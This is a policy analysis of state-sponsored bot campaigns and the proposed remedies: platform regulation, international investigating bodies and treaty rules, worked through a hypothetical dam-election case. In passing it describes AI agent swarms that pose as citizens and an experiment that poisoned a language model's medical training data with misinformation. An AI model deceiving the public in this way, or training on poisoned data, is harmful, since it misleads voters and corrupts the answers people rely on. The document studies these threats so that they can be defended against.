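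A social media company's financial interests may discourage it from acting against bots. Bots increase its monthly active users, which helps it sell advertising and impress shareholders, and the arguments they start can keep real people on the site. Stricklin thought that public anger after the 2016 election had given companies a stronger reason to act. But companies also feared that stricter moderation would encourage Congress to remove their protection under Section 230.

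The EU first relied on voluntary commitments. In October 2018 Facebook, Twitter, Google and others signed a code of practice promising to close fake accounts and label bots. By 2020 national regulators had rated the measures against manipulation "somewhat ineffective", largely because the companies published too little data for anyone to check their work and mostly reacted to bots after the event. A later version of the code is attached to the DSA, and TikTok used it to report the six Romanian networks.

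#### When a platform lowers its standards

A company can weaken its protection against fake accounts without repealing any rule. X once gave a blue checkmark to notable people and organisations whose identity it had confirmed. It now sells the mark to anyone, and the European Commission concluded that this deceives users (*Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). Many readers in B may take the mark as evidence that an engineer praising the dam exists, but it is not.

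Meta's narrower definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour has a similar effect. Rogers and Righetti, cited by Kunst and colleagues, found that the rule now concentrates on "adversarial threat actors". This focus protects activists who coordinate under their own names, but also the app that A might hire.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to adopt measures to detect fake accounts created, often automatically, to post scam advertisements in bulk (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said that millions of these advertisements had received billions of views in the EU. Meta can still contest the finding, which concerns criminals rather than governments. But spammers and state-backed operators sometimes buy accounts from the same sellers, so a platform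 that tolerates spammers' fake accounts probably makes it easier for state-backed operators to get them.

There is less evidence that lower standards bring more state-run bots. Two Six Technologies found no major increase in active Russian and Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026, but its count began after X had started selling checkmarks, so it can't show the effect of that change.

A platform can loosen its rules again at any time, but in the EU it would have to consider the effect on elections in its next risk assessment and could be fined for ignoring the danger. If B were a small country, it would find it much harder to impose such a duty alone. A company that earned little there might prefer to leave, and B's citizens would then lose access to the platform because their government had tried to protect them from 600 accounts.

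## Proposals for an international investigating body

A country targeted by a bot campaign may have little leverage over a large platform, and it cannot send its police into the country where the campaign is run. It could join other targeted countries in paying for investigations, and a joint finding might convince governments that would doubt an accusation from one country alone.

### Hwang and Rosen's agency

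In 2017 Hwang and Rosen argued that hidden authorship encourages these campaigns, because a state that stays anonymous can harm an adversary without damaging its own reputation. They suggested that concerned states jointly fund an independent international agency. Its computer security experts, journalists, social scientists and police would develop ways to detect campaigns, investigate them and publish reports to "name and shame" the people responsible. The agency would also advise its funders on their own defences.

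Hwang and Rosen's second choice was for governments to sign agreements to share intelligence and help one another detect and resist campaigns. They thought governments would accept this more readily than an independent agency, which might publish findings that exposed one of its own funders. But such agreements would deter less, since the public might never learn what the partners had found.

In a 2017 podcast from the publisher O'Reilly, Hwang compared the proposed body to Interpol, the international police organisation, and said that it would catalogue attacks and publicise their methods. Interpol already sends its members "purple notices" about criminals' techniques. It is a weaker model for naming governments, because its constitution forbids activities of a political character, which would rule out work on most of the campaigns Hwang had in mind.

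### A network of observers

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions that would agree on common standards of evidence. The paper is concerned with groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. Vetted researchers could analyse narrowly defined, privacy-protecting data in a controlled environment, and journalists and whistleblowers would add evidence that platforms may not have, such as contracts.

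Schroeder and colleagues propose that an impartial multilateral mechanism evaluate the claims in severe cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which regulators could use to justify fines or sanctions. They want the observatory to improve evidence and speed up responses "rather than impose top-down reputational penalties". But a verified report that A's ministry ran 600 fake citizens would damage A's reputation anyway. The article gives the idea one paragraph and does not say who would appoint the investigators or what standard of proof they would have to meet.

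### Bodies that already exist

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) reviews research but doesn't investigate campaigns, and it has no power to demand data from platforms. IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability* describes the panel as a charitable foundation registered in Zurich. Its scientific panels cover subjects such as AI audits and child protection, and it publishes summaries for policymakers, as the UN's climate panel does. IPIE (2024) announced a $750,000 grant from the Knight Foundation. The Social Science Research Council advertised an IPIE event on topics including why funding and data access were making the field harder to study.

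The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism is closer to Hwang and Rosen's second choice. G7 leaders created it in 2018, and Canada chairs it and runs its secretariat. Its members are the G7 countries and the EU, and its associates are Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and NATO. Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada* records that Poland joined in February 2026.

The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism issued three joint statements in 2025, according to its annual report. One concerned a Russian influence campaign by RT and the Social Design Agency, one of the contractors behind Doppelganger. The others concerned Hong Kong's arrest warrants for people abroad and Iran's attempts to kill, kidnap and harass its opponents. Each statement cited accusations that some members had already made, so the statements added weight to national findings but did not come from a separate investigation.

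The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism came closer to investigating in Moldova, where several members jointly monitored the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, the first time they had tracked a campaign together in real time. Its report on the election counted more than 450 items and linked them "with high confidence" to known Russian operations. The report quotes many of the false stories but gives much less of the technical evidence about who was behind them. It came out on 17 April 2026, more than six months after the vote.

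The EU's Rapid Alert System, started in 2019, connects EU institutions with a contact point in each member state so that officials can share what they know about foreign campaigns. The public can't see what they share. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors found that the system had helped governments exchange information but had never issued an alert or coordinated a joint response.

Civil society groups run a similar network, FIMI-ISAC, named after the EU's abbreviation for foreign information manipulation and interference. Its elections project produced Alliance4Europe's risk assessment *Moldova* and the research behind DFRLab's *Lessons on countering foreign manipulation from Moldova’s 2025 elections* (2025). DFRLab also trained more than 30 analysts for the G7 mechanism and its partners in October 2025. Sharing scarce experts in this way is sensible, but it lets an accused government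 argue that the outside researchers are not independent of its accusers.

| Body | Members | Powers | Access to data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Rosen's agency (proposed) | Concerned states as funders, with expert staff | Investigate and advise | Not specified | Public reports that name those responsible |
| AI Influence Observatory (proposed) | Academic groups, NGOs, multilateral institutions | Verify incidents; regulators enforce | Limited, privacy-preserving data; journalists and whistleblowers | Verified incident reports |
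| IPIE | Scientists, under private trustees | Review research | Mostly published research | Reports and summaries for policymakers |
| G7 Rapid Response Mechanism | G7, EU, Poland and five associates | Monitor, train, make joint statements | Members' findings and public posts | Statements, annual reports, one joint election report |
| EU Rapid Alert System | EU institutions and member states | Share information, coordinate responses | Members' findings | Information for officials |
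| FIMI-ISAC | Civil society groups | Share findings | Mostly public posts | Election reports |

### The chemical weapons inspectors

None of these existing bodies can investigate a government that objects and publish a verdict. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can, though it gained that power only after a long dispute over Syria.

From 2014 an OPCW mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but did not identify who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the culprits, and the team blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. The next year the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In 2020 its new team found "reasonable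 grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Syria had refused to cooperate, so the team relied on evidence such as witness interviews, samples, munition fragments and satellite images. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote.

An investigator can reach a conclusion without the accused state's help if the state's allies can't shut the investigation down. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and eleven countries set up their own team to continue the work. Such a group can't be vetoed, but it consists of North Korea's critics, which makes its findings easier to dismiss.

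The OPCW has advantages that an agency investigating bots would lack. Its members have promised never to use chemical weapons, so a finding against one of them establishes a treaty breach. No treaty clearly forbids the dam campaign. OPCW inspectors can also send parts of one sample to several laboratories, while the best evidence about fake accounts usually sits on a single company's servers.

A bot agency could begin with a narrower job, like the one the OPCW did after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. At Britain's request, the OPCW confirmed the identity of the nerve agent but did not say who had used it. Britain itself accused Russia. In the dam case, the agency could confirm that the 600 citizens were invented and that one operator controlled them, and leave B to accuse A.

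### Investigating the dam campaign

Suppose B belongs to an agency with the wider power to name governments and, a month before the election, asks the agency to investigate the 600 accounts.

| Step | What the agency needs | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A request from B that meets published rules | Other members, if they vote on which cases to take |
| Platform data | Login, device and payment records | The platform, or the government of its home country |
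| Proof | A standard fixed in advance | A, by keeping its orders secret or vague |
| Reply | A's answer by a deadline | A, by stalling |
| Publication | The right to publish without members' approval | Funders, or a platform that claims confidentiality |

#### The complaint

The targeted state's consent should be enough to start an investigation. Election observers already work this way, at the invitation of the country that is voting. According to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Moldova’s parliamentary elections were competitive but campaign marred by cyberattacks* (2025), a joint mission announced on 29 September 2025, one day after Moldova's election, that it had found serious cases of foreign interference. The mission did not need permission from the interfering state.

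Governments could abuse the right to complain to an international investigating body. Some have used Interpol's "red notices", which ask police to locate and detain a suspect, to pursue exiled critics, and they could similarly report a group of exiles as a bot network. The body would therefore have to reject complaints about opinions and ask for initial evidence of false identities or a hidden sponsor. It might also accept complaints from election commissions and recognised research groups, because a government that benefits from a foreign campaign is unlikely to report it.

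#### Platform data

Without login records, the agency would know little more than any outside researcher. In Forskning.no's *Advarer mot påvirkning fra ondsinnede KI-svermer* (2026), a researcher warns that the lack of insight into technology platforms has itself become a threat. American law generally lets a company voluntarily give login records, but not private messages, to a foreign body. A company might still refuse because of users' privacy, the cost, or fear of looking bad.

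If a platform refused a request from the agency, the member countries could respond together. Each could pass a law requiring platforms that sell advertising there to answer the agency's requests, with a court to protect users' privacy. Schroeder and colleagues suggest excluding platforms from app stores or advertising markets if they ignore rules on detecting AI swarms, and countries could use the same penalty here. Thirty countries could credibly threaten this together, though country B could not do so alone.

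Besides the platform, an email provider, a domain seller or an AI company may have useful records, as the Meliorator and Spamouflage cases showed. If the platform refused to share its records, the agency could say so in its report and lower its confidence in the findings.

#### The standard of proof

The agency could make separate findings on whether the accounts are fake, whether one operator controls them and whether the accused state's government ordered the campaign. The "reasonable grounds" standard used by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons would be workable for each finding. It is lower than the International Court of Justice's standard for circumstantial evidence, so the targeted state might need more evidence to justify countermeasures.

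If the ministry's contract asked only for "better public awareness", the agency might have to attribute the campaign to the contractor alone. It would need to resist pressure to blame the ministry as well, since one wrong accusation against a government would make its later reports much easier to ignore.

#### A's reply

The agency would send A its main findings, leaving out anything that could identify a whistleblower, and give it a deadline to reply, perhaps two weeks. A might show that the contractor had invented the bots on its own, or that somebody had forged the invoices.

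A could also ask to take part in the investigation. After the Salisbury poisoning, Russia proposed a joint inquiry, which the OPCW's executive council rejected by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Or A could not answer at all. Hwang and Rosen note that in 2015, 42 countries were more than ten years late with their reports to the UN Human Rights Committee or had never submitted one. The agency should therefore publish on schedule, whether or not A replies.

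Residents of B whose accounts appear in the draft also need a right of reply so that they can correct the record before publication. DFRLab's list of suspected Hindu nationalist accounts, for example, included real Americans.

#### Publication

A report that reached the public three days before the election would hurt the party that supports the dam, even if that party knew nothing about the bots. B's government could time its complaint to cause this. The agency could reduce this risk by confirming quickly that the accounts were fake but waiting until after the vote to say who ran them, unless the evidence was already very strong.

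Publicity can also give a weak campaign the audience it lacked, as could easily have happened with the little-seen cartoons of Sanae Takaichi. According to the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism's annual report, officials gave weekly briefings on foreign tactics during Canada's 2025 election and tried not to amplify particular incidents. An agency could likewise write a full report only when a campaign had passed a threshold for reach or had targeted particular people, and cover smaller campaigns in a regular summary. The threshold has to be public, or people will suspect the agency of hiding whatever embarrasses its funders. Australia's election taskforce already publishes its rules for deciding whether to inform the public.

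*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem: operators learn from public reports of how investigators caught them. The investigating body could publish the campaign's posts, which outsiders can check, and share the technical clues only with platforms and vetted researchers. But the accused state could then complain that it had not seen all the evidence against it.

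Propagandists will probably forge the agency's reports too. In Moldova, Russian videos imitated a BBC report and impersonated a journalist from the investigative group Bellingcat. A single public register of the agency's reports would let journalists check whether a report is authentic.

### Whether exposure deters the sponsors

Hwang and Rosen's proposal depends on exposure having consequences for the sponsor. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism publicised the Social Design Agency's methods in January 2025. Later that year, Operation Undercut, which the mechanism links to the same company, was targeting Moldova. The operation's network on X went down on 22 September, and a replacement was running within 24 hours.

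Some sponsors may even like the attention. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that news of manipulation can cause as much confusion as the manipulation itself. The historian Thomas Rid, who studied leaked files from the Social Design Agency, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that anxious Western coverage had been the biggest boost to the agency's Doppelganger campaign.

The US military, by contrast, reviewed its online influence work after researchers exposed its fake accounts in 2022. An agency that relies on shaming governments may therefore restrain the democracies that fund it more than it restrains Russia. This supports Hwang and Rosen's prediction that governments would prefer to share intelligence. The G7 set up its mechanism a year after they wrote, but nobody has created the independent agency. None of the mechanism's 2025 statements accused a member.

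Putting other governments in charge would not remove the conflict of interest. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends regional mechanisms for monitoring influence operations in Africa, and also describes organised, state-led information strategies in Ethiopia. A regional monitor that included Ethiopia's government would have the same conflict of interest as the G7.

A charter could partly protect the agency from pressure by its funders. They could pay several years in advance, give up any vote on individual reports, and agree that the agency would treat complaints against them like any others. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation went further and proposed a consortium for attributing cyberattacks that would exclude governments altogether. But an agency without governments could not count on national laws to make platforms hand over data.

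The United States is the hardest member to do without, because most of the large platforms are American. It has also run covert accounts itself, and it has closed most of the units that tracked other countries' campaigns. Canada and the European countries could start the body without the United States and use the Digital Services Act to get some data. But that law concerns risks within the EU, so it would be little help to a country like the Philippines, where the US military used fake accounts to attack the Chinese vaccine.

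## Proposals for common rules: bans, disclosure and guidelines

An international agency might prove that one state's ministry had paid for 600 fake accounts posing as citizens of another state, and still be unable to name a treaty the ministry's state had broken. Governments and researchers have proposed rules to fill this gap since the late 1990s. The strictest would ban states from secretly trying to persuade foreign publics, while the mildest would only encourage better behaviour.

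| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | Whom it would bind | What an accuser would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on covert persuasion | No hidden attempts to sway a foreign public | States | The attempt, and the state behind it |
| Compensation | Payment after a campaign | States | The state behind it and, unless the penalty is fixed, the harm |
| Labels | A visible label on state-run automated accounts | States and their contractors | That software runs an unlabelled account for a state |
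| Platform standards | Checks on what ranking software promotes | Platforms | That the company neglected the risk |
| Voluntary principles | Nothing enforceable | Nobody | Nothing, because no legal breach is possible |

### A ban on covert persuasion

*Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) notes that human rights law expressly prohibits only war propaganda and advocacy of hatred. The dam campaign is neither, so a ban would need a new treaty. That treaty could prohibit "hidden influence", a definition of online manipulation that the paper cites. It would then cover the 600 accounts, Iran's invented journalists (if the government was behind them) and the US military's fake Filipinos, but not an ambassador who exaggerates on television.

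Hwang and Rosen thought governments were unlikely to agree to a categorical ban, because psychological operations have long been part of military strategy and online methods are hard to separate cleanly from older ones such as leaflets. A vague ban would be easy to evade. It would also leave out private groups, which can run such campaigns ever more cheaply. They cite, for example, Andrés Sepúlveda, who took part in private efforts to sway Latin American elections with bots and hacking.

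It is hard to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable psychological operations in general, but easier for the dam accounts. A treaty could forbid a state to impersonate another country's citizens without defining what else counts as psychological warfare. It could also deal with private groups by requiring its members to punish them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The military's attachment to these methods is the harder obstacle.

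### Russia's "information weapons"

In 1999, Russia asked for something close to a ban. In comments requested by the UN Secretary-General, it warned of "information weapons". Its definition, quoted by Hwang and Rosen, included "the mass manipulation of a State's population with a view to destabilizing society". Russia wanted an international legal basis for preventing such manipulation, but the proposal did not advance.

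On 12 September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a broader text, the draft *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011), according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs announcement *China, Russia and Other Countries Submit the Document* (2011). Adoption was voluntary, and states that adopted the code would help to curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment".

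That clause concerns what people say, whether or not they hide their identity. If A and B both adopted the code, A could ask B to silence an exile who wrote under her own name about corruption in A's dam company. But the clause might not cover the 600 cheerful accounts, because they might not undermine anyone's stability.

Six countries submitted a revised version to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 9 January 2015*. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015) identifies them as the founding members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional political and security group. The new text no longer mentioned the spiritual and cultural environment, and it included a pledge not to use information networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. The pledge fits the dam case better, since attacks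 on a rival party before an election could well count as interference. But it doesn't mention deception, so Russia could invoke it against the BBC's Russian service, which broadcasts openly.

#### Why the two sides disagree

The code's sponsors argue that each government should control the information space on its own territory, and that foreign powers use the internet to stir up unrest. Some American projects lend support to the second claim. Hwang and Rosen describe ZunZuneo, a text-message social network in Cuba that journalists exposed as an American project in 2014. Its backers hoped to set off "smart mobs" against the Cuban government. In 2011, the year of the first code, reporters uncovered a US military contract for software that would let one person run up to ten false identities.

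Western governments feared that a promise to protect "stability" would license censorship, because a ruling party can treat almost any criticism as destabilising. Russia gave them more reason for concern in March 2022, when it made "discrediting" its armed forces an offence days after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025), in *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, surveyed 384 people and interviewed 30 from countries including China, Iran, Bangladesh and the United States. They found that governments use false information and influence operations to justify censorship. The study recorded the perceptions of people who had experienced these things, so it can't show how often governments do this.

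Neither side has acted in line with its arguments. When Russia co-sponsored the 2015 code, employees of the Internet Research Agency were already posing as Americans. The United States defended the open internet and later paid for accounts that spread lies about a vaccine among Filipinos.

Grigsby's *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* considered whether Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance might win the revised code more support, but it got little. In 2015 a UN expert group that included Russia, China and the United States only "noted" the code and agreed on eleven voluntary norms, none of which deals with propaganda. That October the same three countries were among the sponsors of a draft UN resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015). They could evidently cooperate on information security when they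 did not have to agree on which messages to forbid.

#### The cybercrime treaty

Russia tried again through the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which it initiated. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities". Other governments agreed to a treaty about hacking and fraud instead. Russia plans to ratify it with reservations.

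In January 2027 a UN meeting will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls the protocol another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". States are still arguing over how far independent groups may take part in the convention's meetings. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Researchers who had traced a bot network to a particular country could hardly present their findings under such a rule.

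### Compensation between states

Hwang and Rosen also considered a system that accepts that governments can't entirely prevent these campaigns and lets targeted states claim money afterwards. A state could seek compensation for the harm it suffered, or a set penalty whenever another state used a technique on an agreed list of forbidden ones. Existing international courts would decide the disputes.

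B would struggle to quantify the harm because a campaign's effect on opinion is hard to measure. A fixed penalty avoids that calculation, but governments would first have to agree on the list of techniques, which is much the same task as drafting a ban.

States that broke the rules would also owe reparations, but they would be unlikely to pay, since reparations have gone unpaid even for the use of military force. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1986 it decided that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. The American government had walked out of the proceedings and never paid, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991.

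Hwang and Rosen suggested extradition agreements for private groups, partly so that governments could "maintain a relative monopoly on the most advanced approaches". This assumes that governments would continue to use the techniques. The founders of a firm like Smaat might be extradited while the ministry that hired the firm faced no comparable penalty.

### Labels for state-run bots

A labelling rule would let a government run as many automated accounts as it liked, as long as each one carried a label naming its sponsor. California's law does not require the sponsor to be named.

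Hwang and Rosen mention disclosure regimes as a way to enforce a ban, or at least to track what governments do. One form might be a public register in which each state listed its accounts, including those run by its contractors. Any unlisted account that investigators tied to a state would then be a breach, whatever it had posted.

The law of war offers a partial model. It requires soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians, usually by wearing a uniform, but Hwang and Rosen observe that states have never settled what the online equivalent would be. The duty also applies only in armed conflict, and the law of war permits ruses such as feeding an enemy false information.

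An embassy loses nothing by labelling its scheduled posts, but an invented engineer from B can't pass as a private citizen under a label reading "run by A's foreign ministry". For accounts like this, a labelling rule is in practice a ban. Governments may still find it easier to sign than an explicit ban, because they would be agreeing only to be open about what they publish.

The 600 real engineers who approve posts in an app would need another kind of disclosure, because they are neither bots nor state employees. Kunst and colleagues propose that national law treat the companies behind such apps like political action committees, the American campaign groups that must report their donors. A company would have to register if it met three conditions:

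- it writes or selects much of what users post;
- it ties their posts to a central instruction on timing and targets;
- a political actor pays it for doing so.

The local company that A hired would meet all three, and the engineers would have nothing to register. Kunst and colleagues think American states could adopt the idea soonest, because it regulates money and organisation rather than speech. But it is a national rule, so A could move the company to a country that doesn't have it.

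### Risk standards for platforms

In 2017 Hwang and Rosen suggested that governments jointly press platforms to detect campaigns, share more information with the authorities and tie accounts to real identities. They expected companies to resist anything that made it harder for new users to join. They also worried that clumsy rules would discourage political speech.

Kunst and colleagues now propose more formal rules, under which international bodies would set standards requiring platforms to assess and reduce their amplification of "synthetically coordinated content". A company would face fines if its recommendation software rewarded engagement and ignored signs of coordination. The obligations resemble those in the EU's Digital Services Act, and regulators would introduce them in stages. At first, platforms would only publish their assessments, including the share of widely seen political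 posts they had identified as coordinated. Penalties would follow once regulators and companies had worked out usable measurements.

They want the assessments to cover AI training data as well, because later models can be trained on posts from the open web. They cite an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of a model's medical training text with misinformation made its answers measurably more harmful. Whether a political bot campaign could do the same is untested, though chatbots have already repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

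Like the Digital Services Act, an international standard could work without the suspected state's consent or proof that its government was involved. Kunst and colleagues think this matters because the states most willing to regulate are also the most constrained by the rule of law, while governments that use bot campaigns face little accountability at home.

The proposal is vaguer about enforcement. Kunst and colleagues point to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and campaigners, but the forum can't make binding rules or impose fines. National regulators would therefore have to enforce the standard, and Kunst and colleagues rate the prospects in the United States as poor.

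Signs of coordination are also difficult to define. Fans and protesters also post similar messages at the same time, and an authoritarian government could use an international standard to demand that platforms stop recommending a protest movement. The standard would therefore need to require evidence of a hidden organiser as well as similar posts.

### Voluntary principles

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published the Global Principles for Information Integrity in June 2024. They cover public trust and resilience, healthier commercial incentives, people's control over their own online experience, independent media, and transparency and research. They are recommendations to technology companies, advertisers, news organisations and governments, and no government had to sign them.

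Member states took up some of the same ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. They promised to teach media literacy and strengthen independent media by 2030, and asked platforms to be more open about their systems and give researchers data. They did not promise to stop running fake accounts abroad. Brazil, the UN and UNESCO started an initiative on climate information in November 2024, and a group of countries endorsed a declaration on the subject a year later. The principles have mostly led to work on education and media, where governments already broadly agreed.

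The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that expelled Russia in 2022, similarly advises its 46 members to favour long-term, preventive measures that respect freedom of expression (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

#### A possible European treaty

The Council of Europe may go further. Its committee of experts from twelve countries met four times between January and March 2026 to consider a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026) separates open diplomacy, lobbying and cultural exchange from conduct that is "manipulative, deceptive, coercive or covert". The experts recognised that manipulators can use true information, so the dam accounts would count as manipulation.

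The study also refers to actions meant to undermine the "stability" of democratic systems. Russia and China used the same word in their 2011 code, but the study applies it only to actions that involve deception or concealment. If later drafters kept the word and dropped that condition, their text would be uncomfortably close to the code.

The experts agreed that an instrument was feasible but disagreed on its form. Some wanted a recommendation, which could take effect at once but would bind nobody and would address only the organisation's members. Others wanted a convention or a looser framework convention, which would bind the countries that ratified it and could be open to non-members.

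They also disagreed about criminal law. Supporters of common offences thought they would make extradition and evidence sharing easier, while opponents feared they would restrict freedom of expression. The committee left the question to whoever drafts the text. It also suggested guidance on publicly blaming a state, including standards of evidence and protection against politically motivated accusations.

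On 15 May 2026 the ministers of the Council of Europe's member states asked its Secretary General for proposals on negotiating an instrument, "including a possible framework convention", but set no deadline (*Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, Council of Europe, 2026). The organisation's crime committee had the subject on its agenda in June, according to *Council of Europe Increases International Cooperation on Several Issues* (Plachta, 2026).

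### A narrow rule, and four cases

These proposals suggest a one-sentence rule: *States shall not use, or pay for, undisclosed automated accounts posing as another country's residents.* The rule binds states, so it does not limit what private citizens may say. Its test is deception, which the 2011 and 2015 codes left out, so officials would not have to decide what is true.

The rule allows A's embassy to use a program to schedule a week of posts on a labelled account. It would allow this even if the embassy forgot the label, because an account in the embassy's name doesn't pose as a resident of B.

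If A's ministry orders bots from a marketing firm, the words "or pay for" cover it. In the Doppelganger campaign, Musulan and colleagues note, the companies involved used bots to track the campaign's progress as well as to spread its material. The rule would cover the bots that posed as locals but not the copied newspaper sites. If the contract is vague and the firm comes up with the bots itself, the rule would need a further clause making the state responsible if it knew or should have known about them, as Britain's foreign interference offence does for individuals.

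The network of AI agents that posed as ordinary Americans for Iran in 2026 would breach the rule, because software ran the accounts. However, an accuser would have to prove this, which becomes harder as agents get better at imitating people. Iran could claim that volunteers ran the accounts.

In March 2020 Facebook uncovered a network in which Russians paid people in Ghana and Nigeria, some of them posing as charities or bloggers, to target Americans. There was no evidence of bots, so the rule on bots would not apply. It would also miss the research centre in Latin America.

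The rule also has a smaller gap, because it would not cover bare accounts like those in Meliorator that only "liked" posts and claimed no particular identity. A could use hundreds of them to push the embassy's hashtag into the trending list.

Removing the word "automated" would extend the rule to staff who run false profiles by hand, and an accuser would no longer have to prove that software was involved. To cover the research centre too, the rule would have to forbid states from secretly running or funding any supposedly independent voice in another country's public debate.

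| Case | Narrow rule on bots | Wider rule on hidden sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled embassy scheduler | Allowed | Allowed |
| Firm that a ministry pays for bots | Breach | Breach |
| Firm that adds bots on its own | Depends on what the ministry knew | Depends on what the ministry knew |
| State-run AI agents posing as locals | Breach, if the accuser can prove automation | Breach |
| Human-run front | Allowed | Breach |

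The wider rule, against all hidden sponsorship, has a serious drawback. It would bar governments from secretly funding exile newspapers and human rights groups, which some do because open support could get the recipients arrested. Russia or Iran would be quick to invoke the ban. Drafters could exempt grants that leave editors free to choose what they publish, but people running front organizations would claim the exemption too.

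### Why governments might sign or refuse

A government that signed the narrow rule would give up fairly little, because posts from fake citizens seldom persuade many people and exposure is embarrassing, as the Pentagon found in 2022. The rule would also raise fewer free speech problems than most laws on bots, because a state can restrict its own conduct without restricting its citizens. Russia and China would find it awkward to refuse after years of calling for non-interference, although the rule would not help them control what their own people read.

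Armed forces may see it differently. In a second CNA report from 2020, which the US Navy funded, Stricklin and two colleagues described bots as potentially "a powerful asset in the US government's toolkit". The uses they imagined for American special operations forces included sharing disaster warnings with an embassy, flooding a hashtag to hide the location of a raid, and secretly posting inflammatory material in a foreign language to increase discord. The narrow rule would probably forbid only the last, and only if the accounts posed as locals.

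Stricklin and colleagues warned that people might come to see "US bots" as they saw Russian ones, but suggested that special operations forces seek permission for helpful or defensive uses before governments and platforms restricted automation. They added that there might still be room for military bots afterwards, because regulators could enforce restrictions only through "successful and unambiguous detection". The report gives its writers' opinion, not the Navy's, but the interest was not purely theoretical, since the US military was running its accounts in the Philippines that same year.

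An agreement would also be uneven because some countries have a more open internet than others. China blocks X and Facebook for ordinary users, so few of its citizens would encounter foreign bots there. Beijing would be giving up a tool in return for protection it hardly needs. Democracies would gain more, but they would worry that others were secretly breaking the rules while they complied.

A September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping shows what a narrow promise might achieve. They agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The agreement was not a treaty and had no inspectors. Security researchers saw Chinese intrusions into American companies fall around that time, though the decline had begun earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. They could cite a specific commitment, which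 they could not do if they accused A over the dam.

The Council of Europe's possible framework convention is the most likely place for such a promise, since it could start without Russia and China and admit other countries later. The United States is not a member, but as an observer it could take part in the drafting. Its government told foreign leaders in November 2026 that it opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, and it has joined the legal challenge to the EU's fine on X. Washington might accept a rule on the conduct of governments more readily than the platform standards, because such a rule would not apply to American companies.
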